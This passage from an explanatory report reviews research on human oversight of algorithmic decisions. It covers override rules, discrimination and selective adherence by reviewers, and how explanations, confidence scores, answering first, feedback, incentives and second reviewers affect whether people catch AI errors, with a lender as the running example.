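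How hard it should be to override an algorithm depends on whether the overrides are better than the recommendations they replace, so an organisation needs to measure that before it sets the rule. Allegheny's workers resisted distorted scores even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override them. In Sweden's employment service, caseworkers needed a committee's approval to move someone into job search assistance against the algorithm's recommendation. Their overrides did harm on average, so making them somewhat difficult was probably justified. The same requirement would have made Poland's review even weaker.

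Most organisations instead make disagreeing more work than agreeing by default, since an officer who overrides the model has to write a reason, while one who agrees only clicks a button. Sokol, in an opinion article that Sánchez discusses, recommends that doctors be able to justify either choice with a reason other than the fact that the system recommended it, and that they record that reason. Our lender could ask for a written reason in a random sample of the files where officers agreed with the model. An officer who had not read the file would then have trouble explaining why she agreed.

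## Whether human review prevents discrimination

Lawmakers often require human review to protect people from discrimination, and Article 14 of the AI Act aims partly to protect fundamental rights. But a reviewer who corrects many errors can still leave one group worse off than others if she corrects fewer of the errors that affect that group.

Suppose 1,000 locals and 1,000 migrants with equally good finances apply to our lender. The table uses invented figures to show three ways officers' reviews could still produce unequal results.

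| How review fails | Model recommends refusing | What officers change | Final refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system's bias passes through | 200 locals, 300 migrants | Nothing | 200 locals, 300 migrants |
| Officers add their own bias | 200 locals, 200 migrants | They refuse 50 more migrants | 200 locals, 250 migrants |
| Selective adherence | 200 locals, 200 migrants | They approve 40 of the refused locals and 10 of the refused migrants | 160 locals, 190 migrants |

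Selective adherence means that people follow a system's advice more readily when it fits what they already believe about a group. It is the hardest of these failures to spot, because all 50 overrides in the last row could be correct even though the officers discriminated by letting more of the migrants' refusals stand.

### Recruiters and bankers with a biased model

The most direct test is *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's research service. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants. The applicants had five minutes to do as many sums as they could, which stood in for performance at work. They also received a loan worth €4.30, which then tripled in value, and chose how much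 to pay back.

The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used each applicant's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, and were about 85% accurate, compared with about 91% for the generic models.

Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The recruiters earned more if the person they hired had done more sums, and the bankers earned more if their borrower had paid back more. The researchers randomly gave 477 professionals advice from a generic model, 474 advice from a fair model and 460 none. Those with advice saw an overall grade for each applicant and how each characteristic had affected it. The researchers also warned the generic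 group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals mostly relied on their own judgment. Even when one applicant had a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the fair models no more often than the generic ones. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either kind of model, and those with a model earned no more on average than those without one.

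The models still changed who got the job or the loan.

| Advice | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| None | Professionals favoured women | Professionals favoured Germans |
| Fair model | The bias against men disappeared | The bias remained |
| Generic model | Professionals favoured men | Professionals discriminated against Italians |

The generic model's bias therefore affected people's choices, despite the warning and even though they followed its advice only slightly more often than chance. The professionals also had biases of their own. Before they saw any applicants, 60% said they preferred Germans, and people in each country tended to prefer their own nationality. These preferences affected their choices about equally with a fair model, a generic model or no model. This eases the worry that prejudiced reviewers would use a model's advice to discriminate more precisely, but it also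 means that a fair model did not reduce the effect of their biases.

A model can also discriminate without using gender or nationality directly. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites earlier research showing that hiring tools can disadvantage a group even when developers exclude protected characteristics. The JRC's fair models still used income, which often differs between men and women.

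The experiment greatly simplified hiring and lending. Five minutes of sums stood in for a job, and some participants questioned the list of characteristics and the format of the advice. But the participants hire and lend for a living, and they had money at stake.

### Whose interests reviewers serve

The researchers also interviewed 13 of the professionals and held small workshops with them. The participants distinguished their own biases from those of their employer and of society. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company first.

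Thirteen volunteers can't show how common this attitude is. It would matter at our lender, though, because an officer who overrides a refusal risks blame if the borrower defaults, even if she has been told to watch for discrimination.

The interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a model and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. They thought they were better than a model at judging an applicant's particular situation and "soft" qualities. That may be true, but a preference for people like oneself is also easiest to hide in judgments of soft qualities.

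### When reviewers copy the system

In an experiment reported in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), American participants followed biased advice far more closely. The researchers analysed 1,526 hiring decisions by 528 people recruited online. For each decision, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all four about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unsuitable and helped disguise the study's purpose. Anyone who chose only qualified candidates therefore had to pick two from one group and one from the other.

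The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations and varied how biased they were. These results are for well-paid jobs, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner.

| AI's recommendations | Share that went to white candidates | Estimated chance that a participant chose mostly white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% |
| Balanced | 50% | 48.8% |
| Moderately favour white candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% |
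| Only white candidates | 100% | 90.4% |
| Moderately favour the others | 26.3% | 25.0% |
| Only the others | 0% | 9.3% |

Participants favoured neither group without AI advice, but when the advice was moderately biased, they reproduced the bias almost exactly, whichever group it favoured. Kyra Wilson, who led the study, told the University of Washington in *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases." This may overstate people's resistance to obvious bias, since participants resisted only a little when the AI recommended nobody from one of the groups.

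Distrusting the AI did not reliably help participants, since some who rated its recommendations as poor still moved a long way towards them. Hiring experience made no clear difference either. Participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status chose candidates who defied the stereotype about 13% more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

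The contrast with the JRC's professionals may be partly because Wilson and colleagues made the candidates equally good. Only the AI's advice separated them, and following it did not mean choosing a weaker candidate. In the JRC experiment, the applicants differed in education, income and other ways, so participants always had another basis for choosing between them. Real recruiters face both situations, and are probably most open to a system's bias when they have several good candidates and little time.

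### Selective adherence among citizens and civil servants

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, tested selective adherence in the Netherlands. Participants played school board members who had to choose which of three teachers' contracts not to renew. They saw a short written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 predicting her future performance. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the scores, and others that consultants had. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe.

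In an experiment with members of the public, the researchers gave the lowest-scoring teacher either a typical Dutch surname or the Moroccan surname El Amrani. They measured how often participants of Dutch descent followed the score and let her go. They repeated the experiment with civil servants in February 2021.

| Participants | Followed the score against a teacher with a Dutch name | Followed it against a teacher with a Moroccan name |
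|---|---|---|
| 792 members of the public | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| 1,203 civil servants | 8.3% | 5.0% |

Members of the public were more willing to act on a low score when it fitted a stereotype. The evidence is fairly weak because the result was statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which checks for an effect only in the predicted direction. Most of the difference came from people who thought consultants had produced the scores (12.9% against 6.2%), rather than those who thought an algorithm had (11.6% against 10.6%). The researchers had expected algorithms to make this selective adherence worse, because a number from a machine looks objective, but found no sign of this.

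The effect reversed among civil servants, who were less likely to act on a low score if the teacher had a Moroccan name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. The tax authority had used an algorithm to pick out benefit claims for checking, and nationality was one of its criteria. Officials then wrongly accused many families of fraud, often those with dual nationality, and some had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal a few weeks before the survey.

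That explanation is plausible but untested, since civil servants may have differed from the public even before the scandal. Their answers still depended on the teacher's ethnicity, but in the opposite direction. People may also behave better in a survey than at work.

The scandal is a stronger warning than either experiment. Tax officials checked the flagged claims by hand and could ask families for more information, so the system had the human review that many laws require. The Dutch data protection authority found that both the automated selection and the officials' investigations were discriminatory.

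Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also cite research on courts in Kentucky, where judges were more likely to accept a low risk score for a white defendant and to override a similar score for a Black one.

### Graders who left harsh marks alone

Reviewers may also correct some kinds of error less readily when a machine made them. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to check a student's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. They told each teacher, at random, that either a colleague or an AI had given the mark. The mark was always wrong, either too harsh (the work deserved 8) or too lenient (it deserved 2). A list beside the work showed which of the five answers were correct, so teachers could easily calculate the right mark.

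The paper's main result is the "grading fairness gap", which some press coverage changed to "equity gap". It measures how far a teacher's final mark was from the mark the work deserved, not a difference between groups of students. A teacher who gave 6 to work worth 8 had a gap of two points.

When the original mark was too harsh, the average gap was about 1.4 points if teachers thought the mark came from a colleague and 1.6 if they thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated the increase at 0.3 points, or 22%. When the mark was too lenient, its supposed source made no significant difference. Teachers under 51 and those confident with technology left more of the harsh AI marks in place, although the differences between subgroups were uncertain.

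The experiment didn't vary the student's sex or ethnicity, so it provides no direct evidence about discrimination. It matters here because a biased system usually harms people by being too harsh on them. If loan officers behave like these teachers, they will be slower to correct a wrong refusal from a model than one from a colleague, and most of the harm will fall on any group the model underrates.

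### How child welfare workers narrowed a gap

The best evidence that reviewers can reduce discrimination comes from Allegheny County's child protection hotline. Workers there were less likely to follow scores that a technical fault had distorted. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared the workers' decisions with what would have happened if the county had investigated every child who scored 15 or more out of 20. They found that under this rule the county would have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Under the workers' actual decisions, the gap was 9 percentage points.

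The county then sent the researchers better data. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports these recalculated figures.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
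| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The main finding held up in the second analysis. The first analysis had also found the tool more accurate than the workers, but the second found it slightly less accurate, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer think their data can show which is more accurate.

Workers narrowed the gap without meaning to treat Black and white families differently. They looked at the whole report and discounted facts that seemed irrelevant to it. GroupLens' 2022 article on the study describes one worker who checked a parent's criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse and dismissed a prison term from ten years earlier, although the tool used criminal history in its predictions. If Black parents are more likely to have old convictions, ignoring them narrows the gap.

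The county never let the tool decide alone, which weakens the comparison. Cheng and colleagues had to choose a cut-off score for the tool, and the one they chose, 15, gave the second-largest gap of those they tried. The workers' gap was still smaller than the tool's at every cut-off from 10 to 20.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, object that this baseline is purely theoretical. They compared decisions before and after the county introduced the tool, using records from 2010 to 2020. They estimate that the tool reduced the racial gap in investigations by 3.3 percentage points, from about 11, and roughly halved the gap in how often children were taken into care within three months. Two of the three researchers helped to develop the tool, which is a reason for some caution. But in the randomised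 trial by Grimon and Mills, access to the scores also reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children, although few of the children in that trial were Black.

These findings are compatible. The workers corrected some of the tool's bias, using the tool may have reduced their own, and the combination could have produced a smaller gap than the workers or the tool alone.

### Why the results differ

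The studies' findings conflict less than they appear to, because the studies use different baselines. The JRC compared people who had a biased model with people who had none, and found that the model led people to discriminate against women. Cheng and colleagues compared people who had a tool with the tool alone. By that comparison, the JRC's professionals would probably also be found to reduce bias, since they ignored many of a strongly biased model's recommendations. In the corrected Allegheny figures, the gap barely changed from what it was before workers had the tool. A lender could therefore truthfully report that its officers reduce the model's bias even if the model has made those officers more biased than they used to be.

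Some of the difference is probably real, however. The hotline workers knew things that the tool didn't, such as what the caller had alleged. They were also judging whether a child was in danger now, while the tool predicted events over the next two years. Each hotline decision also involves two people, a caseworker who makes a recommendation and a supervisor who decides. Wilson and colleagues' participants had four minutes, no further information and no reason to prefer one good candidate to another.

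Awareness of bias doesn't explain much by itself. The JRC told its participants that the generic model could make them discriminate, and it still did. The Dutch civil servants may have been more careful because they had just seen a government resign over the issue, an experience that employers can't reproduce in a training course.

No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, so it isn't clear which of them matters most.

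### What one reviewer cannot see

Even a careful, unprejudiced officer with plenty of time may miss discrimination, because it isn't visible in any single file. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, every choice between equally good candidates was defensible, and the bias appeared only when the researchers added up hundreds of choices.

Suppose our lender's model recommends refusing 20% of men and 25% of women with the same finances (the figures are invented). An officer reads 100 files a week, half of them from women. On average, the model will recommend refusing 10 men and 12 or 13 women, but the numbers vary so much by chance that in roughly one week in four she will see more recommended refusals for men than for women. She would need to keep a tally for several months to be confident of a pattern. Across all 10,000 applications, again half from women, the model would recommend refusing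 about 1,000 men and 1,250 women, and chance alone would almost never produce a difference that large.

The lender can therefore find the pattern easily by counting approvals for men and women, but not by asking officers to look more carefully. The choice of test also matters, because a lender that relied on the four-fifths rule would see no problem. The model approves 80% of men and 75% of women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.94, above the rule's threshold of 0.8.

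Group-level monitoring can also show where discrimination enters, provided the lender records the model's recommendations as well as the final decisions. In the example of the locals and migrants, a gap in the recommendations means the model is biased. If the gap appears only in the final decisions, the officers caused it. The lender can then check whether they refused extra migrants or overturned recommended refusals mostly for locals. The overall override rate would not show any of this. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore recommend reviewing overrides for bias, and the EU Policy Lab, in *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), suggests showing decision-makers data on their own possible biases.

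A gap between groups can reflect differences that matter to the decision, so it does not by itself prove discrimination. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that before Allegheny County introduced its tool, hotline workers were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate reports about Black children. The difference was 6 points among children with the same risk score, and between 8.8 and 10.5 points among children with the same estimated potential for future maltreatment. An agency deciding how much of the gap was unjustified would get a different answer from each comparison.

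Monitoring also depends on good data. In the first Allegheny analysis, the share of children whom workers investigated appeared to rise by about ten percentage points after the tool was introduced, but the corrected data showed no such rise. A lender may not know its applicants' ethnic origin, and some groups will be too small for reliable figures.

The lender also cannot tell from statistics which particular women it should have approved. If it finds that its model underrates women, it can correct the model for future applicants, but someone still has to reopen the old refusals and decide them one by one.

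## What to show reviewers and how to organise their work

A lender that keeps human review has to decide what its officers see beside each recommendation, when they see it, and how much time and feedback they get. These choices should help officers tell right recommendations from wrong ones, but a poor design may only make them agree with the model more often. That can look like progress, because if the model is right 90% of the time, officers who agree with it more will usually make fewer mistakes overall, even if they miss more of its errors. To judge a design, the lender has to measure separately how often officers keep correct advice and how often they catch wrong advice.

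### Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing

Developers add explanations hoping that reviewers will notice when the AI's reasoning looks odd. Early experiments seemed to support this, but the AI in them was usually much more accurate than people. People could therefore improve just by copying its answers, as with the fake hotel reviews.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) ruled out that shortcut by using tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Crowd workers judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%. Highlighting the words that had most influenced the AI made no significant difference (88%).

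The average combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, an explanation made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The book reviews were a partial exception, because explanations there helped people catch the AI's errors, most of which people easily spotted by themselves. On both the beer and book reviews, highlights chosen by a human expert did not significantly improve on the AI's own.

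Showing reviewers how the whole model works can make them less likely to correct its errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw the formula behind them, which added $350,000 for each bathroom. One apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the model priced it far too high. People who saw the formula corrected this prediction less than those who didn't.

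The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. In the last experiment, they added a note to some screens that the apartment was unusual, and the difference between the two groups almost disappeared. A lender could do the same cheaply by flagging files unlike most of those the model was trained on, such as one from an applicant with three part-time jobs.

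Those experiments used word highlights, short rationales and simple formulas. Language models can now write a fluent argument for any recommendation, but the newer results are similar. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned above a certain income. They all saw predictions from GPT-4o, and some also saw an explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

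Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People followed the AI more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw none, and a further analysis suggested that their agreement rose at least as much for wrong predictions as for right ones. The extremely persuasive explanations slowed people down and seemed to lead them to agree with the AI less often than the milder ones did, perhaps because the extreme ones were exaggerated. Participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, so a lack of feedback can't explain the result.

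### Splitting the advice into parts

A system can also show a separate assessment for each type of evidence. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. Everyone saw overall advice from GPT-5.1, which was right for 75% of the cars. Some also saw one assessment based on the photos and another based on the specifications, such as mileage and age.

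| What participants saw | Correct advice they kept | Wrong advice they caught | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Overall advice and separate assessments | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Overall advice with an explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| Overall advice and separate assessments, all with explanations | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

With the fullest display, people made the most correct decisions but caught the fewest of the AI's errors. Between the first row and the last, the share of correct advice that people kept rose by 9.6 percentage points, and the share of wrong advice that they caught fell by 8.4 points. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases and these rates stay the same, the fuller display improves accuracy only when 9.6*p* is greater than 8.4(1 − *p*), so *p* must be above about 47%. The display helped here because the AI was right in 75% of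 cases. Someone who always copied the AI would have been more accurate than any of the four groups.

Most of the change came from cars on which the two assessments agreed. For these, showing the assessments raised the share of correct advice that people kept from 70.8% to 80.0%, and lowered the share of errors they caught from 37.5% to 25.0%. The researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement did not indicate that the advice was right. Both assessments also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. When the assessments conflicted, showing them made almost no difference to what people did.

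The figures on caught errors come from only 16 wrongly assessed cars, so they are less certain than the rest. They still give a lender reason for caution if it plans to show its officers separate green ticks for income, employment and credit history, because the ticks look like independent checks even if one wrong salary affects all three.

### When an explanation makes checking easier

Explanations can still be useful despite these failures. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) proposes effort as the reason for many of them. Reviewers weigh the work of checking an answer against the ease of accepting it, so an explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking much easier than doing the task from scratch.

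An AI's explanation doesn't always make its answer easier to check. In an earlier experiment on estimating the calories in a photographed meal, the explanation listed each ingredient with a calorie figure. Checking it took about as much effort as estimating the whole meal, because a person had to estimate every ingredient and add up the results.

Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments with 731 people, in which an AI picked one of four exits from a maze and was usually right about 80% of the time. In the largest mazes, people who saw the AI's route as a highlighted line accepted fewer wrong exits, because they could follow the line to see where it went through a wall. The line did not help in small mazes, where people could easily find the exit themselves. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were no better than no explanation, because people had to trace them step by step.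 When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit.

The maze suited explanations unusually well because the line crossed a wall whenever the AI was wrong. An accurate explanation of a loan recommendation may not reveal that the recommendation is wrong. If the model underrates people who change jobs often, "four employers in three years" will look like a sensible reason for refusal. But the lender can make a mistyped salary very easy to spot by putting the recorded figure next to the payslip and highlighting any mismatch.

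People look at evidence when it is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people examined an AI's verdicts on factual claims. They could open two source documents with buttons on the same screen, and 64% of them opened both for every claim. In earlier studies that offered links to outside sources, only 10% to 28% of people clicked. Participants could use the AI's verdict or ask for more research, and they used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones.

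Adding a written explanation of the verdict, or of the AI's uncertainty, did not significantly change how often participants used the AI's verdicts, but it did seem to replace some of their checking. Without an explanation, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw one. Every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much worse people would have done without them. Participants could also reject a verdict without working out the right answer, which is easier than a loan officer's job.

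### Confidence scores and stated accuracy

A confidence score can help a reviewer decide which decisions to check closely. In the beer experiment, people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence did better than either people or the AI alone. Everyone who saw the answer also saw the confidence, so the result doesn't show how much the score contributed. But Marusich and colleagues cite an earlier experiment of their own in which people made better decisions when they saw information about uncertainty with the prediction than when they saw the prediction alone.

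The confidence score has to be calibrated, meaning that recommendations with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Many models are not calibrated by default. Bansal and colleagues had to adjust their model's scores using cases with known answers before the scores were reliable. A lender can check its own model by grouping past recommendations by confidence and counting how many in each group were right.

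Reviewers will probably not notice a badly calibrated confidence score. Warren and colleagues made the AI's stated certainty unrelated to whether it was right. Participants still used 63% of its verdicts when certainty was high, compared with 47% when it was low. Even a calibrated score may add little if reviewers get only the hard cases. When Agarwal and colleagues sent people only statements the AI was unsure about, showing them the AI's probability made almost no difference.

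The system's overall accuracy is easier to misread, because it depends on which cases are in the test. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, told doctors that an AI for classifying heart sounds was 96% accurate. It flagged 97% of abnormal recordings and cleared 89% of normal ones. These figures imply that most test recordings were abnormal.

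Suppose a clinic uses the same system to screen 10,000 people, of whom 200 (an invented figure) have an abnormal heart sound. The system flags 194 of those 200 and 1,078 of the 9,800 healthy people. Its accuracy is now 89%, and about 85% of its alarms are false. A doctor who remembers "96% accurate" would trust its alarms far too much.

The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to give deployers accuracy figures, which lenders can then pass on to their loan officers. It would be more useful to show officers how often the model has recently been wrong on the lender's own files, with separate figures for recommended refusals and approvals. Recent figures are also needed because an old test result can't show that a system has since broken down.

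### Asking reviewers to answer first

Cognitive forcing procedures make reviewers think for themselves, for example by having them record their own answer before they see the system's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that these procedures reduced overreliance significantly more than simple explanations did, and that they helped people who enjoy effortful thinking the most. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that the procedures also made people follow correct advice less often, and that participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

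The apartment experiments offer some further support. In one of them, people estimated every price before learning there was a model. Those who then saw its formula corrected its large errors better than similar participants had in the two earlier experiments. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to answer first or second, so other differences between the experiments could explain the improvement.

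Schlicker and colleagues did make that random comparison, with 48 people who had medical training: 18 final-year medical students, 19 doctors in specialist training and 11 experienced doctors. Each listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's advice before listening. The other half gave an answer first, then saw the advice and could change their minds.

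The researchers controlled the advice and made it worse every ten recordings. In the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something had gone wrong.

| Recordings | AI's accuracy | Participants' accuracy after seeing the advice |
|---|---|---|
| First ten | 90% | 81.5%, lower than the AI's |
| Second ten | 60% | Higher than the AI's, but lower than people achieved unaided |
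| Third ten | 50% | Higher than the AI's, but lower than people achieved unaided |
| Last ten | 0% | 58.3% (64.6% for those who saw the advice first, 52.1% for those who answered first) |

Participants were therefore less accurate than a good system working alone, and a bad system made them less accurate than they would have been without it. The AI was wrong about all of the last ten recordings, so participants' accuracy on those recordings was also the share of the AI's errors they caught. They missed about four errors in ten, and those who answered first caught barely more than half.

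Having people answer before seeing the AI's answer was supposed to prevent this. That group's first answers did not become significantly less accurate as the AI deteriorated, so the participants could still do the task. But they then gave up some of their right answers. In the last ten recordings, every switch to the AI's answer replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 people (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said they had noticed the decline (41.7% of those who saw the advice first and 33.3% of those who answered first).

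Participants seem to have doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. In the group that answered first, confidence in their initial answers fell although their accuracy did not, and it fell sooner than trust in the AI. Average trust fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, even though the AI ended up wrong every time. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the stated 96% accuracy may have made people overestimate the system. This is plausible, but the experiment can't test it because every participant saw that figure.

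The experiment has other limits. It was small, and almost half of the participants reported no professional experience, although experience made no difference to the results. They had no patient in front of them and no other clinical information. A real system's accuracy would rarely fall steadily from 90% to 0% within 40 cases. The mismatched pictures appeared only when the AI was wrong every time, so we can't separate the effect of the pictures from the effect of the errors. With 24 people in each group, the lower final score of those who answered first is weak evidence that answering first does harm, and it is better to conclude that it did not provide the expected protection.

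Other studies also give mixed results. In the trial of a customised GPT, clinicians improved slightly more when they saw the AI's opinion before giving their own. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people who answered first mostly kept their answers, even when the AI's different answer was correct. People may be more likely to keep a first answer when they are sure of it. Loan officers have little reason to be sure whether a stranger will repay, so they may be more willing to change theirs.

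A recorded first answer is still useful to the lender. It shows how often the model's advice turns a right decision into a wrong one, which the lender can't tell from the final decision alone. Schlicker and colleagues add that it may help reviewers keep their skills. But if it adds 30 seconds to each file, 10,000 files take another 83 hours, so a lender might ask for it only in a random sample.

### Training and feedback

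General training has a poor record of protecting reviewers from a model's errors and bias. Doctors who had taken a 20-hour course in AI literacy still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong suggestions. A warning about discrimination did not stop recruiters and bankers from picking up a model's bias. An officer who has learned how AI can fail still doesn't know which of today's 100 files is wrong. Practice on the lender's own files is more promising because officers get feedback when they see the answers afterwards.

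Reviewers may learn very little from experience without feedback. *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2022) tested whether people can judge the quality of an algorithm by using it. A credence good is something whose quality buyers can't judge even after buying it, such as a car repair that may not have been necessary. The 1,263 participants made estimates with an algorithm's advice but could not tell how good the advice was. Walter reported in The Parliament Magazine that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

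The explanation helped more people recognise that the algorithm was biased, yet their decisions got worse. Walter (2023), in *Human Oversight Done Right*, concludes that spotting bad advice and correcting it are separate skills. An officer may know that the model underrates self-employed people but not by how much, and might then approve too many of them.

Telling people the correct answer after each round worked better, improving their decisions and helping them recognise the bias. Walter recommends feedback mainly for stable settings, where the algorithm, the task and the reviewer stay the same. If the lender replaces its model every few months, officers could apply lessons about the old model's faults to a new one that doesn't share them.

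In studies by Bansal and colleagues and by Marusich and colleagues, explanations led participants to accept wrong advice even though feedback gave them the right answer every time. Our lender also rarely finds out whether someone it refused would have repaid, but it can give officers prompt feedback on facts. If an officer approves a file with a wrong salary and the applicant later proves the mistake, the lender should show that officer the file again.

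### Time, pay and blame

On Vasconcelos and colleagues' account, a heavy workload should increase overreliance because reviewers have less time to spare for checking. The cases of Cigna's doctors and Poland's job advisers fit this, but they don't show how much time reviewers need. Extra time also doesn't guarantee that reviewers will catch errors. People in the used-car experiment had to spend at least 20 seconds on each listing, and they still missed most of the wrong advice.

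If the lender doesn't have time to review every file properly, it should review fewer. Suppose its officers have 100 hours for 10,000 files. They could spend 36 seconds on each, which is too short to open a payslip and compare it with the form, or three minutes on each of the 2,000 files where an error is most likely or would do the most harm. The second plan leaves 8,000 decisions to the model, with the legal consequences of full automation, but under the first, the officers' review would be close to nominal anyway.

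Rewards for accuracy can make people check more carefully. In one of the maze experiments, 114 people earned either one cent or 50 cents for each maze they got right, and accepted fewer wrong exits when the bonus was higher. This experiment shows only that pay helps when people can find the error. *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, 2026) found that people estimating prices gave an algorithm's advice more weight when their pay depended on their performance. Relying more on the algorithm is sensible if it is better than they are, but it won't help them find its mistakes.

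A lender also has to be careful about what it rewards. A bonus for the number of files finished gives officers a reason to skip checks. A bonus for overrides encourages needless changes, and a bonus for avoiding defaults encourages refusals, because nobody counts the good borrowers an officer turned away. The safest measure is accuracy, checked by having experienced colleagues decide a random sample of approvals and refusals again.

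Personal accountability can also push officers towards agreeing with the model, as the experiments on blame suggested. To avoid this, the lender could hold officers responsible for making the required checks, whether or not they agree with the model.

Some failures should not be the reviewer's responsibility. Most of the doctors in the heart sound experiment did not notice that the AI's performance had collapsed, and each saw only 40 cases. Schlicker and colleagues suggest sharing accountability with the hospitals that use such systems and the companies that develop them, since both can track results across many patients.

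### A second reviewer

A second reviewer helps most if they can disagree for independent reasons. The Swedish screening trial got good results with second readings reserved for high-risk mammograms, although it did not test those readings separately. In Berger and colleagues' simulations, however, the person who broke ties often made the same mistake as the AI.

A second opinion can also change how much a reviewer trusts the AI without helping her decide the case. Mishra and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which a second opinion that disagreed with an AI made people rely on the AI less, whether or not the AI was right. When several AI advisers all agreed, people relied on them too much.

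The second officer should see the application before seeing the model's score or her colleague's decision. If the officers disagree, they can compare reasons and look for a fact that would settle the matter. A second model is a poor substitute for the second officer if it was trained on the same records as the first, because both models may make the same mistake.

### What to do, by strength of evidence

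These steps are in order of how well the evidence supports them, not how much good they would do. Few of the experiments involved real loan officers, so even the first steps need a trial at the lender.

1. Don't count an explanation as a safeguard. Large experiments on several tasks, with both old and new kinds of AI, found that explanations can increase agreement with wrong advice.
2. Put the documents that officers need beside the recommendation and highlight any mismatch. The maze experiments support making errors easy to see, and the fact-checking experiment suggests that people will open documents on the same screen.
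3. Have a second officer independently review the files with the highest risk of a serious error. The screening trial is large and realistic, but it did not test the second reading by itself.
4. Give somebody other than the reviewers the job of detecting a faulty model. The heart sound experiment was small, but the hospitals that used a poor sepsis alarm provide a real example of the same problem.
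5. Show confidence scores only after checking them against known results, and replace the provider's headline accuracy with recent error rates from the lender's own files. There is good evidence that people respond to a score even when it is meaningless, but less that a good score helps them catch errors.
6. Tell officers when their decisions turn out to be wrong. One large experiment found a clear benefit, but feedback did not stop explanations from misleading people in two others.
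7. Review fewer files properly instead of all of them in seconds, and reward accuracy, not speed. The evidence on time comes mostly from organisations that allowed far too little of it, and the evidence that bonuses reduce overreliance comes from one small experiment with mazes.
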